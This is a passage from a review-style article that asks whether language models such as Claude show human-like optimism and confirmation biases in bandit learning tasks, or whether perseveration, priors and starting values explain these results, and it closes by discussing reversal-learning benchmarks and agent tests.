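Sugawara and Katahira tested the combined model on simulated players. Some players tended to repeat their choices but learned equally from outcomes that were better or worse than expected. Fitting the two-rate model to these players produced a false optimism bias for chosen options and a false pessimism bias for unchosen ones. Other players had a learning bias but no habit, and fitting them with a model that had a habit but only one learning rate produced a false habit. The combined model mostly avoided both errors in these simulations.

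They then ran a web experiment with 143 people. The two-rate model showed the usual optimism bias with partial feedback and the usual confirmation bias with full feedback. Under the combined model, neither bias was detectable when the trace covered several past choices, but both remained when it covered only the last one. Stefano Palminteri's team had earlier ruled out perseveration using only the last choice, which may be why the team concluded that people learn unequally. In that team's two experiments, with 20 people each, the combined model removed the bias with partial feedback and weakened it with full feedback.

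The combined model doesn't make every asymmetry disappear. In a second set of published data, from an experiment by Niv's team, 16 people had learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones. This bias persisted under the combined model, which estimated almost no perseveration in their choices.

### Ten human experiments reanalyzed

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) found in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that the combined model can itself be biased. They posted the paper on the psychology preprint server PsyArXiv on 17 September 2025. A later version, also a preprint, has a new subtitle and the same main conclusions.

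They reanalyzed ten experiments from four published studies, including those that Schubert and colleagues copied for Claude. The model without a habit showed a confirmation bias in all ten. The combined model still showed the bias in six of them when the bias is measured as αC − αD, the difference between the two learning rates.

To check whether those remaining biases were real, they fitted each person's choices with a model that had a habit but only one learning rate. They used each person's fitted values to simulate 1,001 players with no learning bias, then fitted the combined model to the simulated choices. It showed a false confirmation bias in nine of the ten experiments, and in all ten when they divided the bias by the sum of the two learning rates. The combined model underestimated the habit, and some of the habit's effect appeared as unequal learning. When they simulated biased learners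 without a habit, the combined model did not show a false habit.

Part of the problem was the prior that earlier studies used for the habit strength ρ, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls high values down. In a recovery test on players with both a bias and a habit, fitting with the usual priors underestimated ρ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the bias by 0.031. Fitting without priors underestimated ρ by 0.13 and slightly underestimated the bias. But for players with a habit and no bias, fitting without priors still produced a small false bias.

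That remaining bias comes from having too few choices. In simulations of one full-feedback task, the bias disappeared after about 7,000 choices per player without priors and about 100,000 with them. Most of the original experiments had a few hundred.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore propose comparing the measured bias with the false bias that perseveration would produce in the same experiment. They draw 10,000 groups from the simulated even learners, each the same size as the real group, and calculate the average false bias in each. They count the measured bias as significant only if fewer than 5% of the simulated groups match or exceed it.

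Five of the ten experiments passed this test on the plain difference between the learning rates, and four passed on the scaled difference. Across all ten, the bias was clearly larger than expected from perseveration on both measures, with a plain difference of around 0.1. People seem to learn unequally, but less so than the original studies suggested.

Here are the results for the human experiments behind Claude's three games:

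| Human experiment | Claude's version | Passes on the plain difference? | Passes on the scaled difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues' first, 50 people | Four casinos | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon's team, full feedback, 24 people | Payoffs of both machines | Yes | No |
| Chambon's team, partial feedback, 24 people | Someone else plays | No | Yes |

### Could repetition explain Claude's results?

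Schubert and colleagues did not include a repetition term in any of the equations they fitted to Claude's choices. A learner that updates equally after better- and worse-than-expected outcomes, but tends to repeat its own choices, might therefore account for all three results. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations show that such a learner would appear optimistic about chosen machines and pessimistic about unchosen ones.

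The equal weighting of good and bad outcomes when someone else plays also fits this explanation, because a habit of repeating one's own choices has no direct connection to another player's visits. In Claude's game, the other player used both machines equally often, so discounting that player's losses would raise both estimates and do little to explain why Claude stayed with one machine. The fitted learning rates for good and bad outcomes on watched visits would therefore not need to differ.

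This prediction comes from the equations and should be checked by simulation. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulations of the matching human experiments cannot test it, because they assumed a single learning rate for watched visits. Schubert and colleagues' evidence does not prove that the two rates are equal, since the BIC favors a single rate by default.

Language models sometimes repeat actions regardless of reward. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models in a game with ten buttons. They filled the prompt with a history of random presses, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid poorly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button that had paid best so far. The apparent optimism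 bias in Llama 2 was also smaller in the larger models, as one would expect if some of it came from repetition. But the model families and games differ, so the match is only suggestive.

Newer models also rarely switch. In the version of Wang and colleagues' game where one planet was better, with the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 left a planet only 1% to 2% of the time after finding no gold there, and GPT-4.1 left 10% of the time. Slow learning could explain this, and so could perseveration.

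Repetition cannot explain everything Claude did, because Claude found the better machine in the second and third experiments and so must have used the payoffs. It is unknown whether it used good and bad payoffs unequally, and whether repetition could produce a gap as large as the one in the first experiment, where the fitted rates were 0.86 and 0.08. The real gap in people is about 0.1, so Claude's bias could shrink a great deal and still be larger than theirs.

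Claude's choices could help distinguish asymmetric learning from a habit of repeating choices, without fitting any equation. Suppose its first visit to a casino pays nothing. Its estimate for the losing machine can't then be higher than for the untried one, whatever its learning rates, provided both estimates started equal. If it chose from these estimates alone, it should return to the losing machine on at most half of its second visits. A player with a strong enough habit of repeating choices would return more often. The first experiment should contain about 100 such cases, since it had 200 first visits and about half would have paid nothing.

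A preference for certain letters could also make Claude choose the same machine again. Researchers could prevent this by picking the first machine at random and writing "you played Machine K" in the prompt. They can't do this with people, who remember what they chose.

Schubert and colleagues respond to the objection that some other process might explain their results. They cite a 2022 review by Palminteri and Maël Lebreton and say that no experiment on people has yet confirmed such an alternative. This claim was already doubtful when they published in 2024, because Sugawara and Katahira's experiment had appeared three years earlier. The newer reanalysis partly supports Schubert and colleagues, since the human bias in the first game they copied passed the stricter test on both measures.

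### Noise, starting values and parameter recovery

Claude's answers were close to deterministic at a sampling temperature of zero, but softmax treats choices of the option with the lower estimated value as random. When Claude chose against the fitted estimates, the cause was probably something the equation left out, which would produce the same departure again. The fitting program can adjust the learning rates to fit these regular departures, which it could not do with pure noise.

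Besides perseveration, Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention another possible cause, learning rates that fall over time in a stable game. A player that tallies wins and losses, as a language model could do from its prompt, will stay with its favorite option through several losses late in the game.

The assumed starting values can also make learning look biased when it isn't. In Claude's first game, the equation started every estimate at 0.25, halfway between the two payoffs. Suppose Claude really started at zero and had a single learning rate of 0.5. A first win would raise its estimate by 0.25, twice the increase the equation would give at that rate. A first loss would change nothing, because the payoff would match Claude's estimate of zero. Claude would therefore seem to learn a lot from wins and little from losses.

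In the example where a player chooses K four times, starting the estimates at zero raises the probability of the record under a single learning rate from 0.023 to 0.23, close to the 0.31 under two learning rates. If Claude had started at half a dollar instead, the error would reverse and make Claude seem pessimistic. The prompt gave the two possible payoffs but not their probabilities. A starting value of 0.25 is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody measured what Claude expected. Researchers could fit the starting value as another parameter or repeat the analysis with several values.

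Parameter recovery can reveal many of these problems, but the usual way of reporting it can hide them. Sugawara and Katahira simulated players from their fitted values and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the true and recovered parameters. A correlation can be high even if every recovered value is too high by the same amount, so researchers should also report the average error, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues do. Researchers should also simulate players with a habit and no learning bias, because recovery tests that use only the two-rate model can't reveal when a habit is mistaken for a learning bias.

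Schubert and colleagues report no recovery test, and they fitted each run separately, with only 96 choices per run in the first experiment. Averaging over 50 runs reduces random error but not an error that shifts every fit in the same direction. They used the same priors for the learning rates and β that Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested. With those priors and the narrow one on ρ, the combined model showed a small false bias even for learners with equal learning rates and no habit.

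Researchers can get around the shortage of data by using language models. All 50 runs used the same model weights, so researchers could fit one set of parameters to all of them. About 73 runs of 96 choices would provide 7,000 choices, though the number needed could differ for a model that repeats its choices more than people do.

### Prediction errors inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside a language model for signs of the learning process itself. The best evidence so far comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four people who wrote the casino study also worked on this one.

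Meta's Llama 3 70B played a game in which it chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to earn points. The payoffs were fixed. The model played 100 runs of 30 rounds, the first seven of which were random, and it often found the best route.

They examined Llama's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe it as a combination of a few simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error, a kind of prediction error that also counts the value of the situation a choice leads to. When they switched it off, Llama scored worse and its choices fit the learning equation less well. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make the fit worse.

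This suggests that something like a prediction error affects a language model's choices. But Demircan and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.1 for this game, so their analysis cannot show whether Llama weighs positive and negative errors differently.

They also fitted an equation in which the model only repeats its past actions. It predicted Llama's choices worse than chance, which rules out pure repetition in this game. They did not fit an equation that combined symmetric learning with a tendency to repeat, so that explanation remains possible. They suggest fitting one, since language models are known to repeat themselves.

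*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "dopamine neurons" in language models, named after the brain cells linked to prediction errors. Their activity reflects sudden changes in the model's chance of solving a problem as it writes out its reasoning. Solving a problem this way differs from learning which slot machine pays, and it's unclear whether the same neurons respond to payoffs in a prompt.

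Neither paper carries out Schubert and colleagues' proposal to disable or swap the neurons for prediction errors, and nobody else appears to have tried it. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because disabling neurons that respond to losses could make a model repeat its choices for other reasons.

### Behavioral tests

In a good behavioral test, a learning bias and a habit of repeating past choices predict different behavior. In many proposed tests, they predict the same behavior. For example, if two machines both win half the time, a biased learner and an unbiased learner with a habit both develop a strong preference for one machine.

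A better test offers a choice between a safe machine that always gives 0 points and a risky one that adds or subtracts a point with equal probability. A strong learning bias favors the risky machine, while perseveration favors the safe one. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulations, the bias produced a preference for risk only when it was larger than people's usually is. Claude's apparent bias is much larger, so the test might work for language models. But a player who simply likes risk would also choose the risky machine.

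Vidal-Perez and colleagues designed a task to deal with this. Two of its four machines pay 2 points on average and two pay 1. In each pair, one machine has steady payoffs and the other has variable payoffs. Players first choose between a higher-paying machine and a lower-paying one, and see the payoffs of both. They then choose between machines with the same average, without feedback.

A player with a confirmation bias will have given too much weight to the best payoffs of the good machines, which it mostly chose, and to the worst payoffs of the poor machines, which it mostly did not choose. It should therefore prefer the variable machine in the good pair and the steady machine in the poor pair. A player that likes risk should prefer the variable machine in both pairs. A player that weights all payoffs equally but tends to repeat its past choices should have no preference in either pair.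 The task would be easy to write as a prompt.

### A checklist for a claimed bias

A learning bias in a language model is more credible if it passes these tests:

- It remains when the equation includes a choice trace covering several past choices, without a narrow prior on the strength of the habit.
- It is larger than the false bias that the same method finds in simulated even learners that repeat themselves as much as the model does.
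- The method recovers the gap between known learning rates without a consistent error.
- The result holds under different starting values.
- The model makes choices that a learning bias predicts and a habit does not, as in the task with four machines.
- Any claim that two learning rates are equal comes with an estimate of the difference and its margin of error.

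## Would an ideal learner update unequally too?

Even if Claude's bias passed every test on that checklist, it could still be a good strategy, because a player with wrong estimates sometimes earns more than one with accurate estimates. Cazé and van der Meer argued this in 2013 for games that show only the chosen machine's payoff. Lefebvre and colleagues extended the argument in 2022 to games that show both payoffs.

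### When wrong estimates earn more

The table compares the long-run estimates of three players, calculated with the formula, for machines that pay 1 or nothing. The first player gives positive prediction errors four times the weight of negative ones, the second weights both equally, and the third has the opposite bias to the first.

| Win chances | Equal weights | Positive errors weighted 4 to 1 | Negative errors weighted 4 to 1 |
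|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 0.10 and 0.40 (gap 0.30) | 0.31 and 0.73 (gap 0.42) | 0.03 and 0.14 (gap 0.12) |
| 60% and 90% | 0.60 and 0.90 (gap 0.30) | 0.86 and 0.97 (gap 0.12) | 0.27 and 0.69 (gap 0.42) |

The optimist overvalues all four machines, but under the softmax rule only the gap between two estimates affects the choice. With β at 5, a player with accurate estimates chooses the better machine 82% of the time. Optimism raises this to 89% for the poor pair and lowers it to 64% for the rich pair, where both estimates are close to the maximum of 1. Pessimism has the opposite effects. The two pairs have the same win chances as the machines in Claude's second and third casino games, so with partial feedback a constant optimism bias should have helped in half of the casinos and hurt in the rest.

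Full feedback removes this dependence. A player with a confirmation bias overvalues the machine it chooses and undervalues the other. If it weights confirming results four times as heavily as disconfirming ones and always chooses the better machine, the gap between its value estimates for the two machines grows from the true 0.30 to 0.70 in both pairs.

The player risks settling on the wrong machine. If it comes to prefer the 60% machine, its estimate for that machine rises to about 0.86, while its estimate for the neglected 90% machine falls to about 0.69. It then keeps preferring the 60% machine until an unusual series of payoffs changes the estimates. Lefebvre and colleagues calculate how strong the bias must be for this to happen to a player who always follows the higher estimate. In both of these pairs, the critical ratio of the two rates is about 2.4. They cite a study of people in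 which the ratio was about 3.

In simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues, the benefit of the bias also depended on noise in the player's choices. They compared a player with a confirmation bias to one who averaged all past payoffs, over 1,024 trials in a stable game. Without noise, the averaging player earned about 0.2% more. As noise increased, with β falling from 10 to 5 to 3.3, the biased player earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. The comparison somewhat favors the biased player, because they picked its best learning rates separately for each noise level. They point out that an unbiased player with less noise could do just as well.

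This means the argument doesn't fit Claude well, since Claude's answers were close to deterministic. A preference for certain letters could still act like noise, because it pulls choices away from the better machine for reasons unrelated to payoffs. But the usual explanation for the bias in people is that evolution favored it because quick decisions are noisy, and that has no obvious counterpart in Claude.

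### Agents trained to play well

The earlier simulations compared only a few simple learning rules, and the best of those rules might still be far from the best possible. To get a less restricted standard of good play, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to play only the casino games.

Each network received its last choice, the resulting payoff and a few numbers describing the situation, such as the current casino, and then made its next choice. Training ran for 5,000 episodes, each with new win chances drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The training method, actor-critic, uses one output to choose and another to predict future reward, and it makes choices more likely when they turn out better than predicted. Schubert and colleagues then froze the weights, so a network could learn about new machines only from the results it saw during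 the game.

These meta-trained agents outperformed people and Claude in all three games. Schubert and colleagues fitted the same equations to the agents' choices and found the same asymmetries. In the first game, the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.97, and the rate was higher for positive errors. In the second, the confirmation bias was even stronger than Claude's. In the third, the model with a single rate for visits played by someone else was again the most probable, at 0.85. Schubert and colleagues conclude that in these tasks "it is rational to perform asymmetric belief updating".

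The agents' training weakens the claim that they are ideal, because it used a discount factor of 0.8, which cuts the value of a reward by a fifth for each step of delay. In the first game the casinos came up in random order, so a payoff on the next visit to the same casino counted on average for only half as much as an immediate one. The benefit of trying an unfamiliar machine comes mainly on later visits, so the training rewarded early commitment more than the real game does, and early commitment can look like optimism. Discounting can't explain the results from the second game's full-feedback casinos, though, because a player who sees both payoffs has nothing to gain from exploring.

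### An accurate learner that looks optimistic

The larger problem is how to interpret the fitted rates. Schubert and colleagues chose this kind of training because earlier work had shown that it produces nearly Bayesian players. But when every win chance is equally likely beforehand and never changes, Bayes' rule amounts to counting wins and losses with equal weight. If they are as close to ideal as the argument requires, the agents should have nearly unbiased estimates, yet they appear optimistic under the two-rate model.

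In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) simulated players who follow the counting rule exactly in a game with full feedback, then fitted the usual equation with constant learning rates to their choices. The fit showed an optimism bias for chosen machines and a pessimism bias for unchosen ones, although the simulated players had neither.

This happens because a counting player switches less often than a player with a constant, equal rate. Suppose two machines win equally often. The counting player takes large steps at first, so the first few results push its two estimates apart by chance. Its steps then shrink, so later results bring the estimates back together only slowly, and the player keeps its favorite for a long time. A player with a constant, equal rate keeps taking large steps, so its estimates cross repeatedly and it switches often. An equation with constant rates can match the counting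 player's rare switching only if the rates are unequal. In much the same way, perseveration can lead the two-rate model to fit unequal rates to a player that updates equally.

So this kind of fit can't by itself show that a learner's beliefs are distorted. This applies to both Claude and the meta-trained agents, since Schubert and colleagues fitted only constant learning rates to them. It also weakens their conclusion that unequal updating is rational, because the agents may succeed by updating equally but more slowly as they gain experience.

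Data from people don't settle the question. Godara reanalyzed a full-feedback experiment and found that the counting rule had a slightly better average BIC than the confirmation-bias model (22.1 against 23.3), although the confirmation-bias model fitted the choices more closely before the penalty for its two extra parameters. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* reports that a different Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than unequal learning rates did, including their tendency to stick to one of several equally good options.

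Cecchi and Palminteri have challenged Godara's comparison. In *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, Godara (2026) answers that they applied the counting rule to games with reversals, for which it is unsuitable, and that they fitted one set of parameters to all of a person's games. The second difference greatly changes the BIC penalty for extra parameters. Godara's BIC values imply a separate fit for each game of 24 choices, so two extra parameters add 6.4 points per game, or 25.4 points over four games. Fitting the four games together would reduce the penalty to 9.1 points. Godara also denies having claimed that falling learning rates describe people best, and says only that researchers should allow for them before concluding that a bias exists.

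### The case for a real bias

Godara shows that falling learning rates can imitate optimism, but defenders of the bias can fairly reply that this leaves open whether they did so in Claude's case. At Claude's fitted rates in the first game, one win outweighs seven losses. A player who simply counts wins and losses would rate a machine below an untried one after one win and two losses. After ten wins and four losses, the same player would need seven more losses in a row to rate it that low. The two explanations' predictions therefore differ most in the first few visits to a casino, and Schubert and colleagues' records of Claude's choices could show which explanation fits better.

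Some evidence that unequal rates are useful also does not depend on fitting them. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) gave simulated players the two learning rates and tested whether the bias survived selection. Each player also had a β and a choice trace, which could favor either repeating or alternating. According to the 2024 preprint by Hoxha and colleagues, each generation had 1,000 players, who made 160 choices each with partial feedback. The worst 5% then left no descendants, and the best 5% left two each. Hoxha and colleagues ran this process for 200 generations and repeated the whole run 100 times for each environment.

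The table shows how often the final population had an optimism bias and how often it had a tendency to repeat choices. The ranges cover three ways of timing the reversals.

| Environment | Runs ending with optimism | Runs ending with perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, 5% and 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Stable, 25% and 75% | 100% | 52% |
| Stable, 45% and 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Stable, 5% and 55% | 100% | 52% |
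| Stable, 45% and 95% | 36% | 80% |
| 1 reversal | 84–100% | 0% |
| 7 reversals | 52–96% | 0% |
| 31 reversals | 0% | 0% |

Optimism evolved much more reliably than perseveration. When the machines' payoffs reversed, selection even favored a tendency to alternate. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that repeating a choice helps only after the player has found the better machine, whereas optimism helps the player ignore unlucky losses on a good one.

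With win chances of 25% and 75%, as in Claude's first game, the bias helps a player stick with a good choice. This is surprising at first, because a four-to-one bias would shrink the gap between the player's estimates from 0.50 to 0.35 if the player tried both machines equally often. But with partial feedback, as Lefebvre and colleagues note, the estimate for a rarely chosen machine stays close to where it started. A player who has settled on the 75% machine therefore mostly compares an inflated estimate of 0.92 with an estimate near 0.5 for the other machine.

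Hoxha and colleagues see their result as agreeing with that of the meta-trained agents. The two agree less closely than that suggests, because the simulated players actually had unequal learning rates, while the meta-trained agents' rates are estimates from a fitted model. The simulated players also could not lower their learning rates with experience. Among players with constant rates, optimism may win because it is the only available way to stop overreacting to losses late in a game. Adding players with falling rates would test this.

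The simulations also give a rough idea of how much optimism is useful. With win chances of 25% and 75%, the evolved gap between the two rates averaged about 0.2 to 0.3, and the largest average in any single environment was about 0.5. Claude's fitted gap was 0.78 in its first game and 0.28 in its third. If those fits are accurate, Claude was far more optimistic in the first game than selection would have favored.

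### Telling a useful bias from a harmful one

In all these simulations, the player only has to rank the machines. Inflated estimates reduce earnings once the player must compare a machine with a known amount. Someone who weights positive errors four times as heavily as negative ones values a machine with a 40% chance of paying 1 at about 0.73. If offered a certain 0.60 instead, they would turn it down and earn 0.20 less per trial on average.

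Godara proposes a similar test for people. After the main game, they would learn about a new machine whose payoff lies between what a counting player and a biased player would estimate for an old machine, and then choose between the two machines. A biased learner might overvalue the new machine too, which would make the result harder to interpret. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by offering a fixed payment in the prompt instead of a new machine.

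Researchers could write a list of 20 plays on one machine, with eight wins spread evenly through it, and vary the fixed payment across prompts. A player that estimated the odds by counting wins would take any payment above 0.41, since (8 + 1) / (20 + 2) is 0.41. A player that learned four times as fast from wins as from losses would refuse anything below about 0.73. The payment at which the language model switches would show how much it values the machine, without any learning equation. A language model that switched near 0.41 would have accurate estimates even if the two-rate model classified it as optimistic. One that switched only at a much higher payment would lose money by refusing payments worth more than a play.

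Perseveration or a liking for risk could also make a model refuse fair payments. To check for perseveration, researchers could use a machine that always pays 0.4. A learning bias could not make the model overvalue this machine, so clinging to it would suggest a habit. To check for a liking for risk, they could tell the model that the chance is 40% and see whether it still refuses 0.60.

Another test would use games in which optimism makes even the ranking of the machines worse, such as games with partial feedback and machines that pay out often, or games with frequent reversals. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* uses simulations to explain the effect of reversals. Just after a reversal, most surprises are bad, so a player who learns little from bad surprises adapts slowly. In a stable game, learning little from them tends to raise rewards.

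A fair test has to let the model find out which kind of game it is playing, because a player who doesn't know how often the machines win may do best with a moderate bias that lowers its earnings slightly in some games and raises them more in others. The prompt could state that every machine wins more than half the time, or include enough earlier games for the model to notice. Researchers could then train new agents on that kind of game alone, without discounting later rewards, and fit both the agents and the language model with an equation that allows learning rates to fall. If the agents lost their optimism but the language model kept it and earned less as a result, the bias would be harmful.

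Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models stay optimistic when optimism reduces their reward. They suggest starting from a 2021 experiment by Globig and colleagues, in which people did stay optimistic. Some of the data for a first check already exist from Claude's third game, which had equal numbers of rich and poor casinos. Schubert and colleagues report one pair of learning rates for both kinds together. Fitting them separately would show whether Claude was less optimistic in the rich casinos, as a well-adapted player should be. People apparently are not, as Chambon's team found, and Lefebvre and colleagues admit that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bias maximizes reward.

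## What happens when rewards reverse or options are paired anew?

When payoffs never change, a player can find the better machine early, ignore every later result and still earn nearly the maximum. The models' high winnings in the first planet game by Wang and colleagues therefore do not show whether they would have noticed if the better planet had stopped paying well. A player can also succeed in a game with fixed payoffs by knowing only which of two machines is better, without knowing how much either one pays.

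Researchers address this with two kinds of test. In reversal learning, the better option becomes the worse one without warning, much as in CogBench's restless bandit. In a transfer test, the player learns about machines in fixed pairs, then chooses between machines from different pairs. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) argues that a claim of adaptation needs evidence that the model's behavior changed after the shift, from tests that would reveal if it were still relying on outdated parts of its prompt.

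### A game with three hidden states

In the later planet game by Wang and colleagues, from April 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 had to cope with reversals. Each visit to planet E or planet V gained or lost 100 coins, and a hidden state set the chance of a gain:

| State | Planet E | Planet V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |

Every run started in state 0 and lasted 250 trials. The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes. It also included a warning that the better planet might change several times, without specifying when.

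The program changed the state once the player had chosen the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices in that state, or after 16 trials if it never did. In states 0 and 2 the target was the better planet, and in state 1 it was the planet that had previously been worse. The fixed schedule repeated the states in the order 0, 1, 2. On the random schedule, the program picked either of the other two states with equal probability. Each model played 200 runs per schedule.

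The lose-shift rate is the share of losses after which the player switches planets, and the win-stay rate is the share of gains after which it stays. Perseveration here is the number of consecutive trials after a change of state on which the player still chooses the planet that used to be better.

| Player and schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
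|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

The human figures come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), which used the same states and switching rule but excluded participants with accuracy below 55%.

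All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, so they differed from people mainly in what they did after losses. If every loss had the same effect, DeepSeek would stay with its choice through five losses in a row 84% of the time on the fixed schedule, compared with 26% for Gemini and 3% for people. In the first ten trials after a reversal on the random schedule, Gemini moved steadily to the newly better planet and GPT-5.2 did so more slowly, while DeepSeek still chose about evenly between the two.

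A low lose-shift rate can be sensible. The good planet produces a loss on one visit in five, so a player who leaves after every loss will often abandon it needlessly. On the random schedule, Gemini switched after losses less than half as often as people did but won just as often.

### Problems with the switching rule

Players who do better in this game face more reversals. One who quickly finds each target planet triggers a new state every 7 to 10 trials and goes through at least 25 states in a run, while one who never reaches the target goes through about 16. The extra reversals narrow the range of scores. Choosing by coin toss would win 125 of 250 trials on average, and people won only 12 more.

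The perseveration figures have a different problem. DeepSeek's averages are about 20 and 27, but no state can last more than 16 trials, so the count must continue into later states. This fits the published formula, which stops the count only when the player picks the other planet. If a player stays on planet E from state 2 into state 0, visits to E still count as perseveration even though E is the better planet again.

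On the random schedule, the formula also counts some changes that are not reversals. When the state goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, which happens about a quarter of the time, planet E is again the better one, so staying with E is correct.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent but reduced their regret after a change. These false reversals could explain much of both effects. If a quarter of the changes cause no regret, average regret should fall by roughly 25%. It fell by 21% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5.2.

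DeepSeek's result on the fixed schedule is harder to explain. Its 84 wins are far below the 125 expected from choosing at random, and also below the 100 to 115 expected from visiting the same planet every time. Each wrong choice adds 60 coins of regret, so a regret of 812 coins means about 13 or 14 wrong choices per state, out of at most 16. Never switching planets could not alone produce this result, because a player who never switches is on the right planet in half of the states that have one. Either DeepSeek switched at the worst moments or there is an error in the figures. The records of individual runs should show which.

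A simpler design avoids these problems by reversing the rewards at the same trial for every model. Li and colleagues did this in *Reflection-Bench*, where one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped after trial 20. The five models that scored below 50 out of 100 kept choosing the option that had been better before the swap. Most of the others adapted by using a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

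### Learning from gains and losses

Wang and colleagues fitted the two-rate model to the choices in their game, counting a gain as 1 and a loss as −1. They also fitted an extended version that updates the planet the player did not visit, as if it had given the opposite result:

V(unchosen, new) = V(unchosen, old) + κ × α × (−r − V(unchosen, old))

Here r is the outcome on the chosen planet, α is α+ after a gain and α− after a loss, and κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0, the equation is the ordinary two-rate model. These are the estimates for the fixed schedule:

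| Player | α+, two-rate model | α−, two-rate model | α+, extended | α−, extended | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the two-rate model, Gemini learned equally from gains and losses. This counts against the idea that every language model has an optimism bias, although all eight models that Schubert and colleagues tested appeared to have one.

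Gemini's reluctance to switch can come instead from its high β of 7.4. Suppose its estimate for planet E is 0.6, the true average when E is the better planet, and its estimate for V is 0. One loss lowers the estimate for E to 0.18, and Gemini still has an 80% chance of staying. A second loss lowers the estimate to −0.12 and the chance of staying to 29%. At DeepSeek's learning rate for losses, the estimate for E would stay above zero until the eighteenth loss in a row, by which time the state would already have changed.

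But Gemini's even rates depend on the choice of equation. In the extended version, its rate for gains is more than twice its rate for losses. Wang and colleagues do not report which version fitted better. Neither version includes a term for perseveration, the tendency to repeat choices, and they acknowledge that unmodeled repetition could account for some of the consistency in the models' choices. DeepSeek's rates are the clearest sign of an optimism bias in a recent model, but nobody has yet ruled out perseveration as an explanation for them.

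The human rates also call for some caution. Schaaf and colleagues tested 47 people twice, five weeks apart, and the correlation between the fitted values from the two sessions was about 0.56 for α− and close to zero for α+.

After a gain, κ lowers the estimate for the planet that wasn't chosen, and after a loss it raises that estimate. Wang and colleagues consider only the first effect when they read a high κ as a sign that a model holds on to its choice by lowering the estimate for the alternative, which they compare to confirmation bias. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* argues that this kind of updating helps people adjust quickly to a reversal, since only one of two options can be the better one at any time. Because a high κ amplifies the player's response to both gains and losses, it favors the current choice only if α+ is already higher than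 α−.

### Inferring a reversal

A player can also respond to a reversal by working out that the rules have changed, instead of revising one estimate at a time. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) designed a game that distinguishes these two responses. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $5 or $25 and a wrong one earns nothing. Occasionally, the correct answers to all four words flip without warning.

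A player who infers the flip from its first mistake can answer the next word correctly, while one who learns about each word separately has to get each word wrong before changing its answer to that word. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on that next word was above chance. In those sessions, accuracy on the next word rose to more than 90% for people and about 80% for language models.

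Zeng and Wang used accuracy on that word to select the sessions, so some jump was guaranteed. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was smaller for language models than for people, and among open models it rose with size. Sessions from proprietary models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, qualified more often than those from open models, but there were only 27 of them in all.

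Inferring reversals would also distort a player's fitted learning rate. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can represent a sudden change in belief only as a very large update, so Wang and colleagues warn that a high learning rate in their game may partly reflect the detection of a change.

A model that predicts how people respond to reversals may still fail to adapt to one itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, the model trained to predict human choices, on a game in which the rewarded machine changed once. Centaur's training data had included a similar task with several reversals. When Centaur made its own choices in 32 runs, it shifted away from the previously rewarded machine only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing that machine every time.

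### Reversals in practical tasks

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied the same problem in AI agents that use software tools. The agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked reliably at a time. The reliable group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. Ye calculated the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group after each change and multiplied these shares, so a score of 1 means every call went to the reliable group.

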